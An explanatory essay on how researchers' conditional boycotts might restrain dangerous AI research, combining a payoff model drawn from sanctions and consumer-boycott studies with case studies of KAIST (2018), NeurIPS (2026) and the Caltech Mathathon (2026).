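# Conditional academic boycotts as a restraint on dangerous AI research

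## What is a conditional academic boycott?

A conditional academic boycott is a collective refusal by researchers to collaborate with an institution, such as a university, company or journal, until it meets a stated demand. Researchers rely on one another for data, referees, co-authors, invitations and trained students, often without payment, and a boycott puts pressure on the institution by withholding this help. In March 2018 Toby Walsh and more than fifty other AI researchers boycotted KAIST, a South Korean university, because they feared its new defence laboratory would build autonomous weapons. They announced the boycott in an *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018).

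The evidence on whether such refusals change what institutions choose to research is easy to misread because "boycott" is used loosely. The Oxford academics David Rodin and Michael Yudkin, in *Academic Boycotts* (2010), use it for any systematic withholding of normal professional relations from academics in pursuit of a goal, typically punishment or a change of behaviour. The philosopher JP Messina, in *Academic Boycott* (2021) on the Blog of the APA, adds other goals, such as drawing attention to a cause or avoiding complicity. FIRE, an American free-speech group critical of the tactic, includes the condition in its definition, under which boycotters stay away until the target changes the policies or practices they object to.

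The first two definitions cover more than conditional boycotts. Researchers who boycott to punish the other side, or to avoid complicity, need nothing in return, whereas those who set a condition are proposing a bargain. Parts of that bargain can be missing or badly designed.

### The parts

A union or learned society can officially declare an academic boycott and even enforce it by expelling or fining members, as Rodin and Yudkin note, or individuals can boycott on their own initiative. The KAIST signatories acted as individuals, bound only by their word. Rodin and Yudkin also allow for private boycotts, in which academics withhold contact without ever saying why. A private boycott cannot be conditional in any useful sense, because the target cannot learn what it must do to end it.

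Researchers can refuse joint projects and visits. They can also decline to referee papers, serve on conference committees, share data, assess candidates for promotion, or train an institution's students. Messina's Blog of the APA essay describes a call by medical researchers for colleagues to stop submitting to the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, and stop reviewing for it, until it had a new editor. The effect of a boycott depends on replaceability, meaning how easily the target can find others to supply what the boycotters withhold. A journal can usually find another referee, but a laboratory would have more difficulty replacing the few people who understand a technique.

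The target is the institution whose decision the boycotters want to change, and the demand is what they require it to do or promise. *On Academic Boycotts*, a 2006 report by the American Association of University Professors, describes how a British union, the Association of University Teachers, called for a boycott of Nottingham University. The target was an employer, and the grievance was its refusal to honour a commitment to negotiate over pay. The exit rule sets the condition for ending the boycott and who decides whether the target has met it.

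The Association for Human Mathematics' refusal to help commercial AI companies may harm them, but it is a standing refusal rather than a conditional boycott because its commitments have no exit rule. Mathematicians founded the association in September 2026 to protect their discipline from AI companies, and by 21 October it had 1,008 members, according to *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026), published by the French outlet Actu Alt Plus. The commitments on the association's *Members* page require members to withhold technical labour, mathematical knowledge, consultation and publicity from these companies, but they name nothing a company could do to regain any of this help.

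### What it is not

A moratorium is a pause that researchers impose on their own work. In January 2012, the lead researchers on two disputed papers about H5N1 bird flu, with 37 colleagues, agreed to stop for 60 days any research that would make the virus more transmissible in mammals. They extended the pause and ended it a year after announcing it, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* recounts. By then, three of the leading researchers had argued that work should resume because some countries had met the conditions for it. A moratorium can therefore be conditional too, but the flu researchers stopped their own experiments, whereas boycotters stop working with a collaborator in order to change what the collaborator does.

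A funder can impose a funding ban with a single decision that affects every laboratory that needs its grants, whereas a boycott affects research only to the extent that people choose to observe it. In 2014, for example, the US government stopped releasing new money for certain gain-of-function projects, defined here as work that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or more contagious. HHS, the US health department, said the aim was to allow time to write a new funding policy.

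In a strike, the target's own employees withhold their labour. Google DeepMind's London staff have been moving towards something like this. Fortune (2026) reported in May that their attempt to form a union was part of a wider campaign against Google's military contracts, and that the campaign included "research strikes" in which staff would abstain from work on core products such as the Gemini assistant. By 1 December, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), a vote on union representation for 1,200 employees was near, and the organisers wanted the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. Unlike outsiders, employees can halt the contested work directly, but they risk their salaries. Strikes and boycotts can overlap. Striking academics sometimes ask outside speakers to stay away from their campus, as the AAUP observed, and a speaker who agrees has in effect joined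 a boycott.

An open letter is a conditional boycott only if its signatories commit to withholding something unless their demand is met. The KAIST boycott was an open letter of this kind. Thousands of AI researchers signed a letter in July 2015 asking the United Nations for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, and more than a hundred founders of AI and robotics companies backed a similar letter in August 2017, but neither group undertook to withhold anything if the UN failed to act. Censure also falls just short of a boycott. When the AAUP censures a college administration, it publicises the offence and leaves each academic to decide how to respond. Some may stay away, but the AAUP makes no organised effort to keep them away.

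### Institutions, individuals and governments

In an institutional boycott, participants refuse ties with an organisation but may still have contact with the individuals who work there. Signatories of *U.S. Educators’ Conscientious Objection Pledge to End Complicity in Genocide & Apartheid* refuse to cooperate with Israeli institutions they consider complicit in violations of Palestinian rights, and the pledge uses the phrase "institutional, not individual". The AAUP opposed academic boycotts categorically in 2006 but dropped that position in its *Statement on Academic Boycotts* (2024). It now holds, similarly, that boycotts should not target individual scholars for ordinary work such as publishing, lecturing or collaborating. A boycott of an individual must instead be justified by that person's own professional misconduct. Rodin and Yudkin give the example of a scientist who refuses to employ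 Black researchers.

In its earlier report, the AAUP doubted that a boycott could in practice target institutions without affecting individuals, because refusing to deal with a university inevitably means refusing to deal with its teachers and researchers, some of whom had no part in the offending policy. The KAIST case supports this. Walsh and colleagues refused to host visitors from KAIST, so a doctoral student with no connection to the defence laboratory could have lost a research stay abroad. By the strict definition, their boycott was only partly institutional.

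A distinction that matters more for AI is the one Rodin and Yudkin draw between direct boycotts, which aim to change the target's own conduct, and indirect boycotts, which put pressure on an institution in order to change its government's policy. *It's time to boycott U.S. conferences* (Stockemer, 2026) makes a Canadian case for an indirect boycott. The grievance is trade hostilities between two countries, but the boycott would reduce attendance for conference organisers, who cannot settle a trade dispute. A research director who faces a demand to drop a project, by contrast, can often drop it. According to the AAUP's 2006 report, the real aim of an academic boycott is usually a change in state policy, so the best-known cases apply to AI laboratories only with some care, because failure to change a government's policy is little evidence of whether the same pressure would change a dean's decision.

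The distinction also affects who deserves the pressure. Rodin and Yudkin think a scientist is a fair target only if the research itself contributes directly to the wrong and the scientist intended this or was reckless or negligent about it. Working in a state that does wrong, or taking its research money, is not enough. They use "reckless" to mean going ahead while foreseeing a significant risk. They had in mind research that others misuse, such as chemistry that a state uses in gas attacks. Applying their standard to AI systems that cause harm because their developers fail to control them would be a small extension, and it would cover developers who mean no harm.

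### Which AI research counts as dangerous

The label "dangerous AI research" covers work on three kinds of system. The first is autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. The second is AI that automates its own development by doing the research and engineering that produces the next, stronger system. The worry is that capabilities would then grow faster than people could test them. The third is any system whose developers cannot show that they can control it, which means being able to limit what it does, correct it and switch it off. The second and third kinds are mainly problems of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, while an autonomous weapon can be much simpler.

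People disagree about this list, and those who already refuse to work with AI developers, or want the right to, object to different things. Walsh and colleagues objected to weapons without meaningful human control, which would still allow a great deal of military AI. The DeepMind organisers whom Steinhorn interviewed want to be able to withdraw from work on technology that would help governments kill civilians indiscriminately or conduct surveillance. The Association for Human Mathematics objects to damage to mathematical understanding, society and the environment, most of which would continue even if all weapons contracts ended. Automated research is especially hard to separate from other uses of AI, since a program that writes code for a physicist can also write it for an AI laboratory, and some people want to use such programs to help make AI safe. Researchers also disagree about what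 would adequately demonstrate control.

A petition can work despite such differences because its signatories only have to agree on a text, but a boycott needs a shared demand and people who still agree after the target has made an offer. If a company under boycott gave up weapons work and nothing else, those who joined over weapons would go back to collaborating, the mathematicians would stay out, and anyone worried about self-automating AI would have lost allies and gained nothing. A company that anticipates this can win back the largest group with the smallest concession. Organisers can guard against it with a narrow demand that every signatory shares, but that leaves out what some of them care about most.

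### One sentence from 2018

Walsh and colleagues stated nearly every part of a conditional boycott in one sentence. They declared that they would "boycott all collaborations with any part of KAIST" until the university's president gave assurances that its new centre, opened with the arms company Hanwha Systems, would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control".

The signatories refuse all collaboration with the university. Their next sentence gives visits in both directions and contributions to research projects as examples but does not mention peer review, so a signatory could have argued either way about whether the boycott covered refereeing a KAIST paper. The boycott applies to the entire university, although the signatories objected to only one centre. This gives every other department a reason to complain to the president, but it also penalises those departments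 for a decision they did not make.

The signatories demanded only a promise, and a fairly modest one, since KAIST did not have to close the centre, break with Hanwha or stop defence research. The demand was also direct, because it concerned the university's own work. The words "until such time as" set the exit rule by tying the end of the boycott to the president's assurances. The sentence does not say who would judge whether those assurances were good enough. In the event, the organisers judged for themselves and called off the boycott after a swift reply from the president. The signatories also mention that they had already sought the assurances and not received them, which matters by the standard of Rodin and Yudkin, who hold that academics should try less harmful means before they boycott.

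### Four tests

Rodin and Yudkin propose three tests for whether academics may start a boycott: it should have a reasonable prospect of success, be necessary, and be an exceptional response to a grave evil. Judging whether a boycott worked requires asking afterwards whether the decision changed, whether the refusal held, whom it harmed, and whether anyone could check compliance.

A changed decision means that the target did something it would not otherwise have done. Timing alone cannot establish this, because institutions also reverse course over money, law or a change of leadership. Rodin and Yudkin are right to ask for a realistic mechanism rather than general talk about pressure. Even a real concession may not achieve the boycott's aim. In an essay for the Blog of the APA, Messina gives the example of the campaign against plastic straws, which led coffee sellers to adopt strawless lids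 containing more plastic than the old lid and straw together. In research, the corresponding danger is displacement, where the contested work moves to another institution instead of ending.

Whether a boycott holds depends partly on free-riding, in which some researchers keep collaborating and leave others to make the sacrifices. One proposed remedy is the threshold pledge, which binds its signers only once a set number of people have signed. A boycott that succeeds within days is a weak test of whether researchers will free-ride, because hardly anyone has yet had to turn down something they wanted.

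The main harm to look for is collateral harm, meaning losses to people who did not make the contested decision, such as students and junior staff. Boycotts also harm research, and Rodin and Yudkin point out that merely delaying a new drug may lead to thousands of deaths. Delay may be the whole purpose of boycotting dangerous AI research, but boycotting an entire university also delays its harmless work.

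Compliance is easiest to judge when the boycotters have made a verifiable demand, meaning that outsiders don't have to rely on the target's word to check whether it has been met. Anyone could confirm that the president of KAIST had given an assurance, but an outsider would have needed access to the laboratory to confirm that nobody in the centre was working on such a weapon.

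## When does refusing to collaborate change an institution's choice?

An institution facing a conditional boycott can refuse the demand, meet it, or promise to meet it but carry on as before. Which option its managers prefer depends on how much they value the project, how much harm the boycott would do, and how likely a false promise is to be discovered.

### The target's sums

Let G be the value of the contested project to the target, counting money, prestige and anything else it would lose by giving the project up. Let L be the value, in the same units, of all its collaboration with outsiders. Boycotters withdraw a share p of this collaboration. Replaceability, s, is the fraction of the withdrawn collaboration that the target can replace, from 0 to 1. The lost collaboration therefore costs p(1 − s)L. Adding R, the damage to the target's reputation, gives the full cost of the boycott:

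D = p(1 − s)L + R

We count the target's payoff as zero when there is neither a project nor a boycott. A target that refuses to give up the project gains G from it and loses D from the boycott, so its payoff is G − D.

A target that complies gives up the project and hopes that the boycott will end. Let q be the chance that it does. This chance can be well below 1 if the exit rule is vague, if nobody has the authority to call the boycott off, or if some boycotters have other grievances and stay away regardless. The complying target still bears D with probability 1 − q, so on average it ends up with −(1 − q)D. This is better than G − D only if

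qD > G

In other words, the cost that the target can expect to escape by complying has to be greater than the value of the project.

A false promise lets the target keep G and perhaps escape the boycott as well. Let v be the chance that outsiders catch it. If they do, the boycott goes on and costs D. If they don't, they treat the promise as genuine, and the boycott ends with probability q. A lying target thus escapes with probability q(1 − v), while an honest one escapes with probability q. Honesty improves the chance of escape by vq, which is worth vqD, and the price of honesty is the project. Real compliance therefore beats a false promise only if

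vqD > G

Since v is at most 1, this condition is at least as hard to meet as qD > G, and usually harder. The model also implies that an institution with any chance of getting away with a lie does better to lie than to refuse openly, because open refusal gives it no chance of escaping the boycott. Yet many institutions do refuse openly, presumably because lying carries other risks, such as a second scandal when the truth comes out. If exposure adds a further loss E, the condition for real compliance becomes v(qD + E) > G, which is easier to meet.

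This example uses illustrative numbers and leaves out E. The project is worth 3 and all outside collaboration is worth 20. Boycotters withdraw a fifth of that collaboration (p = 0.2), the target can replace half of what they withdraw (s = 0.5), the harm from bad publicity is 4 (R = 4), and the boycott is certain to end once the target meets the demand (q = 1). Then D = 0.2 × 0.5 × 20 + 4 = 6. Complying is better for the target than refusing because 6 is greater than 3, but whether complying is better than lying depends on v.

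| The target's choice | Average result if v = 0.3 | Average result if v = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | −3 | −3 |
| Comply | 0 | 0 |
| Promise without changing | 1.2 | −1.8 |

If the chance of being caught, v, is 0.3, an institution that falsely promises to comply has an expected loss of 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. This is less than the project's value of 3, so lying is better for the institution than complying. At v = 0.8 the expected loss is 4.8, and compliance is the best choice. The break-even point is v = 0.5, and organisers are more likely to exceed it if they can get inspectors or whistle-blowers into the laboratory.

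Most of the pressure in this example comes from reputation. Without it, D falls to 2 and the target keeps the project. Organisers would then have to withdraw more than 30% of all collaboration to change the target's choice, but p tends to shrink as signatories gradually return to their old partners. The exit rule matters just as much. If q falls to 0.5, qD is only 3, and the target gains nothing by complying, however good the inspection is.

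The example also assumes that compliance can undo all of D, which may not be true once a boycott is under way. Suppose the newspapers have already done the full 4 points of damage by the time the university's president decides. Complying would then save only the 2 points of lost collaboration, which is less than the project is worth. Complying before the boycott began would have avoided all 6 points, so the threat of a boycott could change the president's decision even if carrying it out would not.

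This model leaves out several factors. A president may reject a demand out of pride, even when the university would lose less by accepting it. Rival funders may offer money because others have withdrawn. A government behind the target may value the project far more than the university does, and fund it or insist on it. The model also treats the target as one person, when the people who decide are often not the people who lose. Governments have put economic pressure on one another often enough for researchers to measure some of these effects.

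### How often economic sanctions work

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), the largest early study, starts from the same condition as the model, that sanctions work when defiance hurts the target more than it expects compliance to. The study covers 174 cases from 1914 to 2000, divided into 204 observations because some cases had several goals. Hufbauer and colleagues scored each observation from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They counted an observation as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more. A score of 3 on each scale was therefore enough, which meant that the country partly achieved its goal and sanctions helped substantially. By this standard, 70 of the 204 observations (34%) were successes.

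The size of the demand made a large difference. Sanctions with modest goals, such as the release of a political prisoner, succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 31% for attempts to change a regime and 21% for attempts to stop a minor military adventure. A low G explains this better than harsher pressure does, because the average cost to the target was lower in the modest cases than in the others. D also mattered, since among the modest cases, the successful sanctions cost their targets twice as much as the failed ones.

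The volume of trade between the two countries, the nearest equivalent to L, predicted success poorly. It averaged 33% of the target's trade in successes and 29% in failures. Relations before the dispute predicted success better, with sanctions succeeding in 46% of cases where the countries had been on cordial terms and 19% where they had been hostile. Hufbauer and colleagues think that friends have more to lose and worry less that a concession will weaken them in a later conflict. If the same holds for research, academic boycotts should benefit, since most universities want to keep working with the people who are refusing them.

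Hufbauer and colleagues' account of Yugoslavia shows that a rival funder can more than offset the cost of sanctions. After Tito broke with Moscow in 1948, the Soviet bloc cut off aid and trade, which they estimate cost Yugoslavia 3.6% of its national product. Western governments and the World Bank then sent so much money that the country had a net gain of about 2.5%. The sanctions had in effect made D negative. A laboratory that gains a defence contract because it lost its academic partners could also end up better off.

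Robert Pape is a well-known critic of the 34% figure. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he re-examined the 40 successes that an earlier edition of the study had found among 115 cases. He credited sanctions only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, if the sanctions or the threat of them preceded the concession, and if no other explanation was more credible. Five cases met these conditions. He attributed 18 to military force, including coups, and found no meaningful concession in eight. Another six were trade disputes, which he considers a different kind of contest, and three were indeterminate.

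Some of these disagreements concern basic facts. Hufbauer and colleagues list Greece in 1925 as a country that gave way to a threat of sanctions and a naval blockade from the League of Nations. Pape points out that the League had rejected sanctions and sent a naval demonstration instead. Other disagreements concern what counts as success. In 1976 the United States pressed Taiwan over its nuclear programme. Pape classes this as a failure because Taiwan promised to stop reprocessing nuclear fuel and then continued, which is the false promise in the model. Hufbauer, in *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, counts it as a success for a mere threat, arguing that it dissuaded Taiwan from pursuing nuclear weapons. An institution can break a promise about one activity while the boycott still makes progress towards its wider aim, so organisers should decide in advance whether to judge the boycott by the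 promise or by the aim.

David Baldwin, another political scientist, has considered whether the two sides in the sanctions debate are talking about different things. These two figures do seem to measure different things. Hufbauer and colleagues ask how often sanctions helped, while Pape asks how often they explain the outcome better than anything else does. A researcher deciding whether to sign a boycott needs to know whether it would help, so the first question is more useful. Pape's test of rival explanations is still useful for studying universities, which also change their decisions for financial or legal reasons. He suggests checking how soon the concession followed each kind of pressure and what the decision-makers said at the time.

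Pape also gives reasons why targets hold out: nationalism leads people to accept hardship rather than yield to foreigners, modern states are good at finding substitutes, and rulers can shift the burden onto opponents and people without power. Nationalism is mainly a problem for indirect boycotts, which aim to change a government's policy. A demand that one laboratory drop one project is less likely to provoke it, though the demand may well offend people in the laboratory. Burden-shifting can happen at any university. If doctoral students lose their research stays while the president loses nothing, D may be large for the institution but close to zero for the person deciding.

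### Why a threat may do better than the real thing

Imposed sanctions hurt both sides, so a target that would rather concede than endure them ought to concede before they start. Drezner (2003) reasons in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* that if both sides knew everything about each other and could divide the issue as they liked, governments would make only threats that worked and would never have to impose sanctions. In practice, governments do impose sanctions, because each side may misjudge the other's resolve or doubt that it will keep its word, or because the issue allows no compromise.

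This creates a selection problem. By the time sanctions take effect, many of the targets that would have given in have already done so, and those that remain are the most willing to endure them. Studying only imposed sanctions therefore understates how well sanctions work, including threats of them. The missing cases are hard to find because neither side has much reason to publicise a threat that worked in private. Drezner therefore studied American disputes over trade barriers, labour standards and environmental rules, where officials have to make their threats openly through a set procedure. In these data, a case counted as a success only after the target had carried out its promise, so false promises are less of a problem than in most research on sanctions.

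*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers a much wider range of cases. The researchers searched newspapers and news digests for sanctions threatened or imposed over any issue and found 1,412 cases, of which 567 never went beyond a threat. The success rate is 27% if the target has to give in at least partly and cases without a known outcome count as failures. It is 56% if negotiated settlements also count as successes and cases without a known outcome are excluded. The table counts settlements as successes but includes all the cases, even those without a known outcome.

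| Disputes | Successes when only threatened | Successes when imposed |
|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers (Drezner) | 40 of 71 (56%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Labour standards (Drezner) | 15 of 26 (58%) | 0 of 7 (0%) |
| Environmental rules (Drezner) | 35 of 38 (92%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| All three (Drezner) | 90 of 135 (67%) | 25 of 60 (42%) |
| All issues (Morgan and colleagues) | 262 of 567 (46%) | 314 of 845 (37%) |

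Threats have a higher success rate than imposed sanctions in every row, but the gap is much smaller in the larger dataset. Drezner also expected most successes to occur before anyone imposed sanctions, but in the larger dataset slightly more than half came afterwards. Some targets seem to need proof that a threat is serious. Many of the countries that gave way over environmental rules after the United States had imposed sanctions did so within days, apparently once they saw that it wasn't bluffing. The KAIST boycott looks similar, since the university's president replied before the signatories had given up much.

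None of this means that a threat has a two-in-three chance of working. Hufbauer and colleagues found that nine of their 11 threat-only cases succeeded, but they call these "easy victories" over targets that were probably inclined to change anyway. Drezner also acknowledges that the data are biased, because governments may keep quiet when they expect a threat to fail. Boycott organisers can more safely conclude that it is worth making the threat clearly and leaving time for a reply before withdrawing anything.

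The factors that make a threat more effective are mostly those the model would suggest. The summary of *Replication Data for: Success of Economic Sanctions Threats* reports that threats work much better when the sanctions would cost the target more. Threats also do better, relative to imposed sanctions, when there is less uncertainty between the two sides. Boycotters could reduce the uncertainty about p by publishing their names and what each will withhold.

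The case for recruiting as many people as possible is less clear. Using the strict definition of success, Morgan and colleagues found that sanctions by several countries succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 31% for a country acting alone. But Hufbauer warns that large coalitions often weaken their sanctions to reach agreement. Organisers of a boycott letter could likewise reduce a promise to refuse all joint work to a promise to skip one conference, which would attract more signatures but lower p.

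### Corporate boycotts and reputation

Sanctions research provides little evidence about R, because it measures cost mainly in lost trade and aid. Studies of consumer boycotts, which target organisations rather than states, fill some of that gap. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, King (2008) found that media attention made companies more likely to concede to boycotters, and that this effect was stronger for companies whose reputation had recently declined. King concluded that boycotts get most of their influence from the damage they can do to a company's reputation.

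King's later study, *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011), separated two ways boycotters can hurt a company. They can disrupt its access to money and customers, which King measured by its share price, or damage its image through the press. According to Northwestern's Kellogg School of Management, his sample consisted of 133 boycotts of 177 companies between 1990 and 2005, all covered by five national newspapers. Share prices fell by an average of 0.5% after a boycott was announced. If the boycott lasted, they fell by an average of 0.7% for each day of national coverage, which could happen even when consumers kept buying as before.

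R can do damage even when p is close to zero. A university has no share price, but its applicants, donors and prospective staff read the news. King found that well-regarded companies were better protected from the initial fall in share price but more exposed to bad press. Formal organisations, public demonstrations and celebrity endorsements all helped boycotters get coverage, but had no effect on the share price. The academic equivalent of a celebrity endorsement is probably a famous signatory, whose name may add more to R than their refusal to collaborate adds to p.

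This research is less precise about success rates. King cites estimates that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some sort of concession, which may be a small one. The estimates leave out boycotts that got no press coverage, which probably did worse. They also leave out companies that gave in quietly before anyone announced a boycott, and counting those would raise the figure.

Two of King's examples show how companies have responded to boycotts. In May 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement that he said reinforced racial stereotypes. Toyota soon withdrew the advertisement and announced that it would also increase its spending with minority businesses by 35%. The original demand was easy to meet, and anyone could check whether Toyota had met it. In 1990 a Christian group boycotted Burger King because it objected to the television programmes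 the company sponsored. After two months Burger King bought advertisements in national newspapers declaring its support for traditional American values on television.

The model leaves out Burger King's response. A target can spend money on repairing its reputation without changing its conduct or having to lie about it. In the worked example, a publicity campaign that cost 0.5 and undid all the damage to reputation would leave the target with 3 − 2 − 0.5 = 0.5, more than it could get by complying.

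Public attention is also limited. UT News' *The Emerging Downside of Consumer Boycotts* (2017) counted only 213 boycotts in the six largest American newspapers between 1990 and 2007, and argued that the surge since then was probably overwhelming the public and making each boycott less effective. King similarly told the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research that, with so many companies under attack from both left and right, a target might do better to wait until the news moves on. Academic boycotts of AI laboratories are still unusual enough to make headlines, but that advantage would fade if they became common. Once the press coverage ends, a boycott has to rely on the collaboration it withholds, which in the worked example was worth 2, less than the project's 3.

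## What have boycotts in AI research won so far?

Three public disputes in AI research since 2018 have involved a refusal to collaborate or something close to one. AI researchers boycotted KAIST over its defence laboratory, a Chinese science federation withdrew travel money from the NeurIPS conference over a rule on sanctioned institutions, and mathematicians petitioned against a contest at Caltech in which teams would use AI on unsolved problems. Each time, an institution or company made a concession within days, while the press was still covering the dispute. But the concessions were easy to make, and it is often hard to tell how much the protest contributed to them.

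### KAIST, 2018

KAIST opened its Research Center for the Convergence of National Defense and Artificial Intelligence on 20 February 2018. In their open letter, Walsh and colleagues quoted press reports that the centre would apply AI to military weapons and join "the global competition to develop autonomous arms". They were also worried about its partner, Hanwha Systems, because the Hanwha group was involved in producing cluster munitions, which more than 100 countries, though not South Korea, had agreed to ban. Norway had excluded the group from its pension fund on ethical grounds.

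Walsh first asked privately what the centre was doing. He told the magazine Times Higher Education (*Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears*, 2018) that he had been trying to find out since early March. He had heard that it was working on four autonomous weapons projects, including a submarine. By the time he and 55 other researchers had an open letter ready for release on 4 April, he still had no assurance from the university.

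KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, issued a statement after the magazine contacted the university, saying he was "saddened" by the threatened boycott and denying any intention to work on lethal autonomous weapons. He said the centre would develop algorithms for logistics, unmanned navigation and aviation training, and that KAIST's role was to educate the researchers and give advice. He promised that KAIST would do no research "counter to human dignity", including work on autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control", a phrase taken from the letter.

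Shin had formally met the demand by the day the letter was due out, but Walsh kept the boycott in place because he thought KAIST had left "some questions unanswered" and wanted to consult the other signatories. On 9 April he announced that they had accepted "this clear commitment" and would again visit KAIST, host its researchers and work with them, as Times Higher Education reported in *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018). The magazine reported no new terms, so the signatories seem to have spent the five days deciding whether to believe Shin.

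Walsh and colleagues had mentioned in their letter that a United Nations group was due to meet in Geneva on 9 April to discuss autonomous weapons. A dispute with a famous university gave supporters of a ban a timely example, so the signatories stood to gain from publicity whether or not KAIST changed its plans.

The timing is good evidence that going public produced the answer. Walsh had asked quietly for about a month without getting an assurance, and Shin gave one as soon as a magazine was about to print the accusation. The timing is weaker evidence that the threat to withhold collaboration mattered. The 56 researchers, who were spread over 30 countries and all based outside South Korea, could withdraw only a small part of the outside contacts of a university with 60 professors in AI alone. But they included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the field's best-known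 people, and their accusation would have embarrassed KAIST even if they had kept hosting its students. In the model's terms, p was small and R was large. A letter with the same names and no boycott might have drawn the same reply, although the boycott probably made it a bigger story.

Whether KAIST changed its research is much harder to establish. Shin said the centre had never planned such weapons, in which case his promise required no change to its research. But it may have obliged KAIST to abandon or redesign as many as four projects if Walsh's information was right. Walsh had that information second-hand, and Shin had every reason to deny it.

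Both men may have been describing the same work. Korean media had reported that the centre was working on unmanned submarines equipped with AI, and Shin's own list included unmanned navigation. An engineer who writes software to steer a crewless submarine can honestly call it navigation research, while a reporter who learns that the submarine will be armed can reasonably call it weapons research. The demand did not rule this out, since KAIST could have helped build an armed submarine and kept its promise as long as people kept meaningful control over when it fired.

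Shin's promise covered KAIST but not its partner, Hanwha. Hanwha's engineers could have learned from KAIST's staff and then built a weapon at the company, which would have displaced the work without breaking the promise. Walsh had called Hanwha's involvement a serious warning sign, but the signatories' demand covered only the joint centre, and they did not ask for inspections.

The promise may still have been useful. A university that has never ruled out such weapons can accept a contract for them and argue that it has broken no promise. After April 2018, KAIST would have risked a charge of lying as well as a new boycott, which is the extra loss E in the model. That risk could help a president turn down a proposal from an arms company or a ministry, but only if there was a fair chance of somebody finding out about the project.

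### NeurIPS, 2026

In late March 2026 the organisers of the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the main AI research conferences, published a rule that would have barred papers from researchers at any institution under US sanctions. Eduardo Baptista reported for Reuters on 27 March that the conference had previously barred only organisations on the US Treasury's Specially Designated Nationals List, which the government often uses against militants and drug traffickers. The United States has put hundreds of Chinese companies and universities on its trade blacklists, so the wider rule could have excluded many Chinese researchers.

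On Friday 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a national federation, announced that it would stop accepting members' applications for funding to attend NeurIPS. It would instead direct members to conferences in China, or to international ones that "respect the rights and interests of Chinese academics". NeurIPS reversed the rule and apologised later that day.

CAST's action resembled a funding ban as much as a boycott. Withholding money reduces free-riding, because a member who wants to break the boycott has to find other funding. It also shifts the burden onto people on the boycotters' own side, probably most of all onto junior researchers, who are less likely to have grants that would pay for the trip.

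CAST only implied what would end its boycott. Its remark about respecting Chinese academics suggested that NeurIPS could regain its support by dropping the wider ban, but Baptista reports no promise to restore the money if it did, which left that decision to CAST. If the organisers had valued the ban, they would have had to give it up without knowing whether Chinese researchers would get their funding back.

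According to the organisers (NeurIPS, 2026), the conference handbook had linked to a government sanctions tool that covered many more restrictions than the conference had to observe. They attributed this error to a misunderstanding between the NeurIPS Foundation, which runs the conference, and its lawyers. They wrote that they had never meant to go beyond their legal duties, and that they had corrected the link and clarified the text.

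This explanation is plausible. The correction restored the earlier policy, which the organisers describe as consistent with that of ACM and IEEE, two large professional societies in computing and engineering. A conference also gains little by rejecting papers it is free to accept. Yet the organisers had defended the wider rule on the grounds that the foundation had to comply with US law, and they withdrew it only after an outcry in China and the loss of CAST's support. The mistake can explain how the rule came about without explaining why the organisers dropped it within days.

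Pape suggests testing rival explanations by checking the timing and what the decision-makers said. The evidence here is mixed. The reversal came very soon after CAST's announcement, but the organisers thanked "the community" for bringing the problem to their attention and did not credit CAST. They would also have had difficulty consulting lawyers, finding the error and agreeing on a correction in the few hours after CAST acted. They were probably rechecking the rule already, in which case CAST may have hastened a change they would have made anyway.

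The lawyers' answer mattered more than the pressure did. If US law had required the wider ban, dropping it would have exposed the foundation to legal penalties, and losing Chinese participants would probably not have changed its decision. Because the law didn't require the ban, G was close to zero and slight pressure was enough. The organisers kept the older restriction on organisations on the Treasury's list, which they still considered compulsory. Boycotters should therefore find out early whether an institution is acting by choice.

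Compliance was easy to check, since anyone could read the corrected policy. The effect on relations with Chinese researchers is less clear. The organising committee for the NeurIPS conference that opens in Sydney on 6 December includes a tutorial chair from Peking University and a track chair from Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, so Chinese institutions have not cut all ties. But some authors may have begun sending their work elsewhere after seeing how easily a foundation in California could exclude them, and correcting the handbook would not necessarily bring them back.

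### The Caltech Mathathon, 2026

The Caltech Mathathon was a contest organised largely by undergraduates. On an early version of its website, Caltech Mathathon (2026), the organisers invited a hundred teams to spend 40 hours on open problems in mathematics, using the most advanced AI models, and then defend their results before leading mathematicians. They planned the contest for 9–11 October and offered teams more than $1 million in credits for using the models. Their supporters included Anthropic and a mathematics programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, but not yet OpenAI. By early September the organisers had moved the start to 30 October, and Anthropic and OpenAI had together promised $2 million in credits, or $20,000 for each team.

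Some mathematicians complained to the organisers and suggested ways to restructure the event, then went public when the replies did not satisfy them. In their *Open Letter about the Mathathon* (2026), Chu, Reynolds and colleagues called on the organisers to suspend the contest and abandon it entirely. Doctoral students at Caltech signed first, and professors from other universities soon followed, including the Fields medallist Peter Scholze. Hundreds of mathematicians eventually signed, according to the podcast Learning Curve, in *How a Student-Led AI Math Contest Became a Lightning Rod*.

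The signatories' main complaint was that mathematicians would have to spend weeks or months verifying hurried proofs without pay or credit. Undergraduates might lack the expertise to check what the models produced, and the contest's rules did not require them to write up their results for other researchers. Some mathematicians would also have to abandon projects because a team had reached the same result first. The signatories also argued that 40 hours was too short to understand a serious problem, and that AI companies would use the students' work as advertising.

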